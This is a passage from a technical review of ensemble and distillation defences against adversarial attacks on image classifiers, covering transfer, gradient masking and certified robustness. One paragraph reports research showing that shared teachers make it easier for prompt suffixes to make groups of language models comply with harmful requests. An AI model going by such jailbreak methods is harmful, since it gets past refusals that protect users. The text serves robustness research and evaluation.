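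The experiments suggest that most of the gain in robustness comes from the gradient term. Wang and Liu averaged the probabilities of three ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 and tested them with transferred PGD attacks at a budget of 0.03, roughly 8/255. Accuracy was 60.6% both without either diversity term and with only the soft-label term. With both terms it was 77.3%, and reducing the soft-label term to a quarter of its strength lowered this only to 75.0%. An earlier method that penalises similar gradients and uses hard labels scored 74.7%. With five members, the full method scored 78.1% and the best competitor 77.6%. The attacks came from an undefended ensemble, which is usually a weak surrogate for a defended target.

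E-SMAD also gives ensemble members different soft labels, but derives them all from one teacher. Naseem and colleagues divide the teacher's logits by temperatures that vary by class before computing the probabilities, and they arrange the temperatures differently for each of three students. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, BIM succeeded on 40.5% of the images that the ensemble had classified correctly, compared with 99.5% for the teacher. But PGD succeeded on 88.7% and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100%.

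BIM and PGD used the same budget, step size and number of steps, so the 48-point gap between them suggests gradient masking. High temperatures make this likely because they encourage large logits during training. When the model then runs without the temperature, its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and its gradients nearly vanish. Combining the students added little, since individually they averaged 41.8% under BIM and 87.8% under PGD, within about a point of the ensemble.

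### Defending a model known only through its outputs

A company may want an outside firm to protect its classifier without revealing the weights. For this setting, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose DUCD, a distillation-based method, in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*. The defender queries a single target model with images, trains a ResNet-18 to match its logits, and then protects this copy with randomized smoothing. "Universal" in the title means that the method works with any architecture and against attacks in several norms.

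Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy versions of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, no L2 perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For example, σ = 0.5 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a radius of 0.64.

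On CIFAR-10, the copy of a ResNet-34 had 93.0% clean accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with 93.2% for the target. When the defender had only images from a slightly different distribution, the copy reached 89.1%. The next table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly with a guaranteed L2 radius of at least the stated size.

| Method | Access to the target | Radius 0.25 | Radius 1.0 |
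|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier black-box defence | Outputs | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| DUCD | Outputs | 76.0 | 49.2 |
| Standard randomized smoothing | Weights | 75.4 | 45.4 |
| DUCD's smoothing applied to the target | Weights | 77.5 | 49.4 |

DUCD's lead over the earlier black-box defence is not very informative, because that defence scored barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The last row gives a more useful comparison, where working from outputs alone lowered DUCD's score by only 1.5 points at the smaller radius and 0.2 at the larger one.

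The L∞ results are not credible as stated. Li and colleagues report 76.1% certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.25, about eight times the usual budget, yet L∞ attacks in the same paper succeeded nearly 100% of the time. They note that many attacked inputs fail certification, but this doesn't explain the high certified score. The L∞ figures are also almost identical to the L2 ones, even though a perturbation of a given L∞ size can have a far greater L2 size.

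The guarantee covers the copy, so the company has to deploy the copy instead of its own model. Li and colleagues also suggest using the copy as a filter that passes only certified images to the original, but the original's answers would have no guarantee. A service that allows a stranger 20 million queries has a larger problem, because an attacker could use the same queries to build a surrogate.

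A defender could extend DUCD by training the copy on the average output of several targets. The copy would then have the same limits as other models trained on averaged outputs, including errors that the targets share.

### Disagreement as a warning

An attack that fools only some models makes the models' outputs differ. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) analyses a unanimity rule alongside voting and averaging. A defender can use unanimity to detect attacks by rejecting any image on which the models give different labels. An attacker then has to make every model choose the same wrong label, which is harder than fooling a majority.

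The disagreement term $D$ from the distillation loss gives a finer signal. For the probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02, $D$ is 0.17 using natural logarithms. If all three models gave 0.37, the average would be the same but $D$ would be zero.

Deng and colleagues' transfer test indicates how often a student and its teachers might disagree on an adversarial example. With one convolutional and one transformer teacher, 39.6% of the adversarial examples that fooled the student also fooled the teachers, compared with 46.5% and 49.8% for pairs of teachers of the same type. Comparing the student with the mixed pair would have exposed around 60% of these attacks. But the attacks targeted only the student, and an attacker who knew about the comparison would target both student and teachers.

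Copies of one network make a poor attack detector at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They would expose the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues describe, which fool only one copy, but almost no successful attacks on an ordinary network at this budget are such bugs. Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks disagree on clean images more often than ordinary networks do. A detector built from robust networks would therefore reject more clean images unless its threshold were looser, which would also let more attacks through.

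### Queries, latency and shared errors

An ensemble of $K$ similar models needs about $K$ times the computation of one model per input. Running them in parallel keeps the delay close to that of the slowest model but needs more hardware. A distilled student avoids this, though *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists computation among the main difficulties of training with several teachers, along with deciding how much each should contribute. DUCD is resource-intensive at both stages. Its 20 million queries would take about 56 hours at 100 queries a second, and Li and colleagues used 4,000 noisy samples per image in their main certification tests. An operator may also limit queries to hinder attackers, which would hinder an outside defender too.

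Combining models also helps less when they share training data. If three models each misclassify 30% of attacked images independently, a majority vote is wrong on 21.6%. If they all fail on the same images, the vote is wrong on 30%, and the two extra models add only computation. Ilyas and colleagues found that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, so the second case is more realistic for copies trained on one dataset. Devvrit and colleagues' three TRADES networks come close to that case, since their vote kept 54.9% accuracy, less than a percentage point above a single TRADES network.

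## Making the members of an ensemble fail on different inputs

Some researchers try to keep ensemble members from sharing any feature an attacker can exploit. This seems to contradict the proposal to look for features that many models share.

### How shared weaknesses limit a vote

Suppose an attack fools each of five models on 30% of images. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three models fail together is

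$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k}=0.163$$

so a majority vote is wrong on 16.3% of images.

Now suppose that a shared weakness lets the attack fool all five models on 20% of images, while each model still fails on 30% overall. On the other 80% of images, each model fails with probability (0.3 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.125, and at least three fail together 1.6% of the time. The vote is wrong on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.016 = 21.3% of images. With 25 models, the error falls to 1.7% in the independent case but only to 20.0% with the shared weakness, because adding models cannot reduce the error on the 20% of images that fool them all.

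An ensemble can also be more accurate than it would be if its members failed independently. Five models that each fail on 30% of images make 1.5 errors per image on average, so their errors can be spread so that no image fools more than two models, and the majority vote is always right. Voting raises the error rate when the members are weak. If an attack independently fools each of five models on 60% of images, the vote is wrong on 68.3%.

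The members of an ordinary ensemble seem to share weaknesses. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples made on separately trained surrogates. A single network kept 16.1% accuracy, an ensemble of three kept 16.4% and an ensemble of nine kept 17.0%. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports a similar result for ensembles whose members each see a differently transformed copy of the image. Adding members did not increase robustness, and most of the protection came from members whose transformation can't be reversed.

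### Diverse predictions and misaligned gradients

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from 2019, keeps each member's top prediction on the correct label but pushes the members' probabilities for the other labels to be mutually orthogonal, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020). For a picture of a cat, one member's second choice might be "dog" and another's "truck", so a perturbation that moves the first member to "dog" may not move the second. Stronger attacks later showed that ADP was less robust than it first seemed.

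*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) tries to reduce the overlap between the perturbation directions that fool each member. Many directions can fool a given model, and a perturbation transfers from one model to another when its direction fools both. The method therefore trains the members to have loss gradients that point in different directions.

Misaligned gradients give an ensemble only limited protection. If two linear models have gradients of equal length, and $S$ is the cosine of the angle between them, an L2 attacker who wants to fool both does best by moving in the direction midway between the gradients. This raises each loss $\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ times as fast as an attack on that model alone, or 0.71 times as fast if the gradients are orthogonal. To fool three of five equally robust members with mutually orthogonal gradients, the attacker needs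 only √3, or about 1.7, times the budget that fools one. Under an L∞ budget, misalignment may give no protection. Two members that rely on different pixels have orthogonal gradients, but the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε and so attack both at full strength.

Real networks are also curved, so gradients that are orthogonal at an image may line up a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) gives an upper bound on the chance that one targeted attack fools both of two models, $F$ and $G$:

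$$\Pr(\text{both fooled})\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model has for the attacker's target label, and $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the gradients. $S$ is now the highest cosine similarity between the models' gradients at any input, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the gradients change as the image changes. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. It falls when the gradients are less similar, and also when the models are smoother (smaller $\beta$).

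The experiments in *TRS* support training an ensemble to have gradients that are both orthogonal and short. An ensemble trained only for orthogonal gradients had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 pixel levels. Adding a penalty on gradient length, measured at the point near each image where the gradients are longest, raised this to 50.5%. Accuracy fell to 15.1% at a budget of 0.02, which is still below the usual 8/255. The penalty probably also makes each member individually more robust, so diversity may not explain the whole gain.

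### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argue that neither predictions nor gradients are a good measure of shared weaknesses. They look for the weaknesses directly, using a procedure much like the one Ilyas and colleagues used to build images from non-robust features. Take an image $x$ with label $y$, such as a cat, and an unrelated source image $x_s$ with label $y_s$, such as a ship. For member $f_i$, DVERGE looks for a slightly altered ship to which layer $l$ of that member responds as it does to the cat:

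$$x'_i=\arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_i^{\,l}(z)-f_i^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The result still looks like a ship to a person, but $f_i$ tends to label it "cat". If another member, $f_j$, also labels it "cat", the two members share the weakness. The diversity of a pair is therefore the average loss that each member has when it tries to read the cat from the other's altered ship:

$$d(f_i,f_j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{f_i}(x'_j,\,y)+L_{f_j}(x'_i,\,y)\big]$$

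Training can't simply maximise $d$, because it has no upper limit. DVERGE instead trains each member to give the other members' altered images their source label, which is "ship" in this example:

$$\min_{f_i}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i}L_{f_i}(x'_j,\,y_s)$$

DVERGE's members start from ordinary training and then take turns updating their weights, each on images made against all the others. Every member changes, whereas Tramèr and colleagues kept the other networks fixed in ensemble adversarial training. A member can lower its loss without learning robust features, as long as its fragile features differ from the others'. This lets the ensemble stay more accurate on clean images than adversarial training does.

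Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each member with an L∞ budget of 0.03. Of the attacks that fooled one DVERGE member, only 3% to 6% fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. In the ensemble with misaligned gradients, more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three members.

The DVERGE ensemble was also more robust than either earlier method under both transfer and white-box attacks, and its robustness rose as it grew from three to five to eight members. The transfer test was strict in that an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 attacked versions of it correctly. But the surrogates in the main test were ordinary ensembles, which are often weak surrogates for a defended model. Accuracy remained low under white-box attacks and transfer attacks with large budgets, because DVERGE spreads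 weaknesses among the members without removing them.

### Orthogonal layers

LOTOS compares the members layer by layer. A layer amplifies some directions of change in its input more than others, and the directions it amplifies most are its top singular vectors. If the same direction is amplified strongly in two members, a small perturbation along it can disturb both. Let $f$ and $g$ be the same layer in two members, with singular vectors $v_i$ and $v'_i$. LOTOS measures how strongly each layer responds to the other's top $k$ vectors:

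$$S_k(f,g)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\Big(\big[\|f(v'_i)\|_2-m\big]_+ +\big[\|g(v_i)\|_2-m\big]_+\Big)$$

The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ replace negative values with 0, $m$ is the largest response that goes unpenalised, and the weights $w_i$ give at least as much importance to the top vectors as to later ones. With $N$ members and $M$ layers, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}L_{CE}(F_n(x),y)+\frac{\lambda}{MN(N-1)}\sum_{n<n'}\sum_{l=1}^{M}S_k\big(f_n^{(l)},f_{n'}^{(l)}\big)$$

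For example, suppose both layers multiply their top direction by 1 and every other direction by 0.1, with $m$ = 0.5, $k$ = 1 and $w_1$ = 1. If their top directions are the same, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the directions are orthogonal, each response is 0.1, which is below $m$, so the penalty is zero. In experiments, using 15 directions instead of one lowered transfer by less than a percentage point, so LOTOS normally uses one. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone also worked, which allows the members to have different architectures.

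Smoothing the networks in an ensemble can make attacks transfer more easily between them, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues designed LOTOS to counter this. They smoothed networks by clipping each layer so that it amplifies no direction by more than a set limit, which makes the network's output change more slowly as the image changes. As they lowered the limit, individual networks became more robust, but a larger share of the successful attacks on one member also fooled another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues likewise found that smoother networks make better surrogates.

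This seems to contradict *TRS*, where smoothness reduces transfer, but the two papers define smoothness and transfer differently. Smoothness in LOTOS limits how fast the output changes, while in TRS it limits how fast the gradient changes, although TRS also tries to keep the gradient small. LOTOS measures transfer as a share of the attacks that fooled the first model, while TRS measures it as a share of all inputs. Suppose an attack fools the first model on 90 of 100 images and both models on 54, and smoothing lowers these figures to 40 and 32. The transfer rate rises from 60% to 80% by LOTOS's definition but falls from 54% to 32% by TRS's. Both papers' findings can therefore be true of the same pair of models.

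The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under transferred PGD attacks. The middle column shows the effect of clipping the layers without LOTOS's penalty. Clipping is less precise with batch normalisation, so the researchers removed the batch normalisation layers for some tests, apparently including the comparison of ensemble sizes.

| ResNet-18 ensemble | No change | Clipped | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
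| Three members | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| Size comparison, three members | 16.4 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Size comparison, nine members | 17.0 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Three members, with TRS | 30.8 | 35.9 | 41.5 |
| Three members, with adversarial training | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |

In the first row, clipping accounts for 4.9 of the 6.0 points gained, so orthogonal layers add little. The size comparison is much better evidence for diversity. A single clipped network had 26.2% accuracy, and an ensemble of nine reached only 27.5%. Going from three LOTOS members to nine added 12.9 points, as one would expect if the members' failures overlapped less. On top of adversarial training, however, LOTOS added 1.6 points in total, not much more than the variation between runs.

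### Allocating weaknesses to different members

DVERGE and LOTOS train all the members together, which takes a lot of memory. *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains each member separately on its own altered copy of the data. A Fourier transform splits each image into frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail. The method leaves the high-amplitude frequencies unaltered for every member, because they contribute most to the image and are harder for a small perturbation to change. It alters the low-amplitude frequencies differently for each member, by adding random noise or using a targeted attack.

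Zhang and colleagues also plan which member will have which weakness. They sort fragile features by the error an attacker can cause with them, such as turning a cat into a dog or a cat into a ship. A majority vote can withstand an error if more than half the members resist it. With five members, the developer can alter the training data so that three resist the cat-to-dog attack and a different set of three resist the cat-to-ship attack. If this works perfectly, an attacker can cause any given error in at most two members. They report significantly higher robust accuracy than most of the earlier ensemble methods they tested, with similar clean accuracy.

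Using amplitude to identify robust features is a shortcut. The strongest frequencies in natural photographs are usually the low ones, so the choice is consistent with Meta Invariance Defense, which reports that attack-invariant features lie mainly in low frequencies.

### Equally accurate models that fail differently

Ensemble members can be diverse without losing much accuracy, because a dataset often allows many models that are almost equally good. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best.

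Suppose an attacker builds a set of perturbed inputs $S'$ against the deployed model $\hat f$, and the operator considers switching to another model, $f$. If $L_{S'}$ is the error rate on those inputs and $H_{S'}$ is the share of them on which the two models disagree, then

$$\big|L_{S'}(f)-L_{S'}(\hat f)\big|\le H_{S'}(f,\hat f)$$

If the attack makes the deployed model wrong on 80% of inputs, a replacement that disagrees with it on only 10% of inputs must be wrong on at least 70%. Switching models can therefore help much only if the two often disagree on the attacked inputs. Even then it may not help, because with more than two classes the replacement may choose a different wrong label.

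Two models that are each 98% accurate on clean inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, but their clean accuracy doesn't limit how often they disagree on attacked inputs.

For linear models, Hsu and colleagues calculate exactly how much of the attack carries over. An L2 attack of size η on a model with weights $\hat w$ lowers another model's margin on each input by

$$\eta\,\|w\|_2\cos(w,\hat w)$$

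A model whose weights are at 60 degrees to the attacked model's loses half as much margin as one whose weights point the same way, and a model at 90 degrees loses none. Other differences may not help. For example, shifting a decision boundary without rotating it changes some predictions but leaves the new model vulnerable to the same direction of attack.

Hsu and colleagues attacked the best of a set of small decision trees and tested the others on the same perturbed inputs. Trees whose clean predictions differed more from the best tree's were generally more accurate under attack. This mainly supports switching models after an attack. An attacker who expects several models can target all of them, although Hsu and colleagues found that switching could still help against such attacks on decision trees. They also prove that combining sufficiently diverse models can improve robustness.

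An attacker who saw several trees reconstructed the training data more accurately when the trees were chosen to be as different as possible than when they were similar. Publishing a diverse ensemble may therefore increase robustness but reduce privacy.

### Certified ensembles

An ensemble can also have a guarantee that doesn't depend on a particular attack. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to the whole ensemble, treating its combined prediction as that of one classifier. The certified radius has the same formula as in DUCD, so the ensemble helps by giving the correct label more consistently on noisy copies of the image.

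To make its members less alike, CEAR trains them with Gaussian noise of different standard deviations, ranging from 0.5σ to 1.5σ, where σ is the base value. It also trains them on soft labels at different temperatures. The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method classified correctly with at least the stated L2 radius. Both CEAR versions use an average that gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy.

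| Radius and σ in testing | One network | Earlier ensemble | CEAR, same noise | CEAR, varied noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.25, σ = 0.25 | 59 | 61 | 65 | 63 |
| Radius 1.0, σ = 1.0 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 20 |

Varied noise helped at the larger radius but hurt slightly at the smaller one. These scores are much lower than those Li and colleagues report for standard smoothing at a radius of 1.0, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

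Sadig and colleagues also attacked one member at a time and measured how often the attack succeeded across the ensemble. At an L∞ budget of 0.03, the success rate was 60.1% for the earlier ensemble and 46.0% for CEAR. A version of CEAR whose members shared one noise level had a rate of 48.3%, so varied noise seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. CEAR also adds noise at test time to make gradients less useful to an attacker, so gradient masking may account for some of the lower success rate, though it doesn't affect the certified scores.

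### Counting the attacks that break a group of models

Transfer rates describe pairs of models, but an attacker may want to break a whole group with as few inputs as possible. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure this directly. For a group of $M$ models, let $C(x')$ be the set of models that a perturbed input $x'$ fools. The systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of perturbed inputs that together fool at least a share $1-\delta$ of the models, divided by $M$:

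$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac1M\,\min_{V}\Big\{|V|:\Big|\bigcup_{x'\in V}C(x')\Big|\ge(1-\delta)M\Big\}$$

Suppose an attacker wants to fool eight of ten models. If one perturbed input fools six and a second fools two more, the attacker needs two inputs and the score is 0.2. If each input fools only one model, the attacker needs eight inputs and the score is 0.8. A low score indicates what the paper calls a vulnerability monoculture.

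Finding the smallest set exactly is too hard for large groups, so the researchers attack all the models at once, set aside those that fail, and repeat the attack on the rest. A better attack might need fewer inputs, so this method gives an upper limit on the true score, and a low estimate is stronger evidence than a high one.

The experiment compared three groups of 20 digit classifiers. Members of the first group differed only in starting weights, those of the second also in training data and regularisation, and those of the third in architecture as well. The third group was clearly the hardest to break with few inputs, but it consisted mostly of convolutional networks, while the other two used only simple fully connected ones. The score is set to 1 when no set of inputs reaches the target, so a group can also score highly because its members are individually robust.

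The researchers then trained the most diverse group on labels from a single teacher. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the models fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. Distilling every member of an ensemble from one teacher may therefore undo some of the benefit of different architectures.

Language models showed a similar pattern. For a group of six, an attacker needed an average of 3.26 prompt suffixes to make every model comply with a harmful request. The average fell to 3.07 after the models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 1.73 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus. For a more varied group of eight, it fell from 5.41 to 4.07 and then to 3.82. Some of the fall may have another cause, because further training can weaken a model's refusals whatever the teacher. Training each model on a different teacher's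 outputs would show how much of the fall comes from sharing a teacher.

### Sharing robust features and differing in fragile ones

Under the invariance proposal, a feature's use by every model suggests that it is robust, so a developer should rely on it. The diversity proposal leads to the opposite advice, because a shared feature lets one perturbation fool the whole ensemble.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if members share robust features but use different fragile ones. Suppose each of three members adds up two numbers and is right when the total is positive. A robust feature contributes +1 and a fragile feature contributes +2. The attacker can reverse one fragile feature but can't change the robust one. If all three members use the same fragile feature, reversing it leaves each with 1 − 2 = −1, and all three are wrong. If each has its own fragile feature, only one member is wrong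 and the majority vote is still right. Sharing the robust feature does no harm here, because the attacker can't change it. An attacker who could reverse two fragile features would still make the vote wrong, unless the members gave the robust feature enough weight to outweigh the fragile one.

The best evidence for combining DVERGE with adversarial training comes from Yang and colleagues. Their five-member ensemble had higher clean accuracy and resisted transfer attacks better than one trained adversarially without DVERGE, but it did worse under white-box attacks with larger budgets. They suggest this is because a network has limited capacity, and the fragile features it learns leave less room for robust ones. Whether the combination is worthwhile therefore depends on which attacks the developer expects.

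Other results support the same idea more weakly. LOTOS gained only 1.6 points over adversarial training, and half of that came from clipping. The Fourier method follows the idea most closely, since all its members receive the same strong frequencies but different weak ones. However, its comparison with other ensembles doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the strong frequencies. In Devvrit and colleagues' work, a vote among networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART beat a vote among three TRADES networks by 2.4 points. This suggests that ensembles of robust networks also benefit from differences among their members, although those networks may differ in their robust features as well as their fragile ones.

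None of these experiments varies the overlap in robust features separately from the overlap in fragile features. The choice of surrogate also favours the combined approach. The transfer attacks on DVERGE with adversarial training came from ordinary ensembles, and LOTOS used ordinary and clipped networks as surrogates. Adversarially trained surrogates would be a harder test, because the ensemble members still share their robust features.

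## What remains under stronger attacks

In 2024, a new ensemble defence had a reported robust accuracy close to the best on the *RobustBench* leaderboard, and above it on one dataset. Within months, a stronger attack removed most of that robustness. The dispute that followed shows how much a defence's apparent robustness depends on who tests it and how.

### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

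Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan introduced the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It draws many predictions from a single network and combines them.

The defence first turns each image into a stack of versions at several resolutions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, it makes copies 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, scales them back to full size and stacks them with the original. It also adds random noise to each version, shifts it randomly by up to three pixels, and makes small changes to its contrast and colour. The network therefore receives 12 channels instead of the usual three and labels the whole stack at once.

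The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on each layer of a ResNet-152. When they attacked the network's final output, the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the last few layers. If the full network labelled a dog "car", the classifiers on earlier layers still labelled it "dog". Attacks aimed at early or middle layers mostly fooled layers in the same part of the network.

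A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. If $z_{ic}$ is the logit that predictor $i$ gives class $c$, the rule computes

$$u_{ic}=z_{ic}-\max_{c'}z_{ic'} \qquad\qquad s_c=\operatorname{median}_i(u_{ic})-\max_i u_{ic}$$

and chooses the class with the highest score $s_c$. The first step stops a predictor from dominating through very large logits. The second favours classes with consistent support over classes that one predictor strongly prefers. For intermediate layers, which differ in quality, the third-highest value replaces the median.

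Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" logits of (3, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 10). Averaging the logits gives "dog" the higher score, 3.7 to 2. CrossMax gives "cat" 0 and "dog" −2, so it picks "cat" despite the third predictor's large "dog" logit.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had two broader reasons to expect robustness. People's eyes constantly make small movements, so the brain classifies a stream of slightly different views, and the stack of noisy copies imitates this stream. They also proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people, as attacks on their model did. With a very large budget, an attack split a pear into two apples and turned an elephant into a green, spiky dinosaur.

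### The reported results

The table gives percentage accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with a budget of 8/255. The last row shows the *RobustBench* records at the time.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41.4 | 46.9 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Plus intermediate layers | 53.1 | 67.9 | 46.3 | 47.9 |
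| Three such networks | 71.9 | 78.1 | 48.2 | 51.3 |
| Earlier record | – | 73.7 | – | 42.7 |

Without adversarial training, the defence nearly matched the CIFAR-10 record and beat the CIFAR-100 record by more than five points. But each of its CIFAR-10 scores comes from only 128 test images, so the margin of error is about eight points either way.

The scores may also be too high. After both attacks had run, the three-network version had 37.3% accuracy left on CIFAR-100, not 48.2%. The higher figure apparently comes from passing the finished adversarial images through the model again, since new random noise would let it classify some of them correctly.

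### The re-evaluation and the reply

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) tested the defence with an adaptive attack. The corrected version reports a drop in robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Dataset | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | about 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9 | about 14 |

They diagnosed gradient masking because the loss around each image was spiky and a unit test that checks whether an attack finds adversarial examples known to exist passed only 60% of the time.

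The design of CrossMax offers another explanation. In the median version, a class that more than half the predictors rank first scores exactly 0. Small changes to the image leave that score at 0, so an attacker can't use its gradient to find out how to lower it.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, but its attack had a serious error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output, not from the original image. The perturbation reached about 16 pixel levels after two rounds and 31 after four, and could in principle reach 160. The re-evaluation's authors acknowledged the mistake and corrected the results.

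Fort also ran an attack within the budget on a stronger version of the defence than the public demonstration model that Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues had used. He reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the corrected 14%, but less than half the original 48% and well below the adversarially trained record-holder's 42.7%. The two sides therefore disagree much less about the remaining robustness than their first exchange suggests.

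Fort adds that some successful attacks also change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most of the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road, and they also mistook a sea for a mountain. This fits the earlier finding that people misclassify many of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that the best robust model gets wrong. But two chosen images are too few to tell how many successful attacks work this way, and a short list of answers makes agreement more likely.

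The case is also evidence against treating meaningful-looking attacks as a sign of robustness. The model's gradients produced recognisable apples and dinosaurs, but small perturbations still made it misclassify most images.

### Random ensembles that hide their gradients

AutoAttack missed so much partly because of how it treats random models. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, point out that its version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks. It omits the Square attack, a query-based method in the standard version that needs no gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the randomised version for their main results because it is stronger against randomness, but it is a poor choice if the model also masks its gradients.

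Boytsov and colleagues produced extreme gradient masking almost by accident. They put a denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, at a learning rate of about one millionth. The combined model kept its clean accuracy, and a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, but an attack that bypassed the masking succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The denoiser had no component that normally blocks gradients, so inspecting the architecture would not have revealed the problem.

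Black-box attacks could partly expose the masking in a single model, but not in an ensemble of three such models with one picked at random for each query. An attacker who alters a few pixels and sees the score change can't tell whether the pixels or a switch of model caused it. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the denoisers, the ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Failed query attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness when the defence is randomised.

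### Nine defences under adaptive black-box attacks

An adaptive attack can be black-box. In 2020, *Beware the Black-Box* tested nine recent defences against an attacker who has some or all of the training images but not the defence's weights. The attacker relabels the images by querying the defence, then trains a surrogate on them. The surrogate imitates the defence, including some of its mistakes, and the attacker uses it to build transfer attacks.

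The study measured how many more adversarial examples each defence classified correctly than an undefended network did. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack. A different group of seven did the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

Adaptive diversity promoting, which trains ensemble members to have different second choices, did slightly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 and about as well as none on Fashion-MNIST. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than the undefended network's, so a weaker classifier doesn't explain the result. Another ensemble, which assigns each class a codeword and trains its members to output it, also did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 against all but the weakest attacker.

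Only one defence, Buffer Zones, made a large difference on both datasets. It gives each of several networks a differently transformed image and rejects the input unless all of them agree. With eight networks, it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under a momentum attack but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Rejection helps the defence because a rejected image counts as a failed attack and gives the attacker no label for training the surrogate. Three of the study's four authors had proposed Buffer Zones, so an independent test would be useful.

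The defences that failed did so against attacks that were weak by current standards. The surrogate was a small convolutional network with no adversarial training, and the study left out attacks that rely on queries alone.

### RobustBlack and the value of plain adversarial training

Most research on black-box attacks tests them against undefended networks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) instead ran 13 of them against models from the *RobustBench* leaderboard, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's prediction, so errors the model made without an attack didn't count.

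The table gives the percentage success rates of three of the strongest attacks. LGV samples many variants of a surrogate. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries to the target. The first two columns compare networks of the same architecture, and the third shows Swin-L, a large transformer at the top of the leaderboard. All the surrogates had ordinary training.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
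|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| BASES | 81.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| TREMBA | 89.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

A simple defence from 2020 stopped nearly all of these attacks. The most successful attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was Square, which uses no surrogate model, and its success rate was only 16.1%. Extra iterations or queries made little difference.

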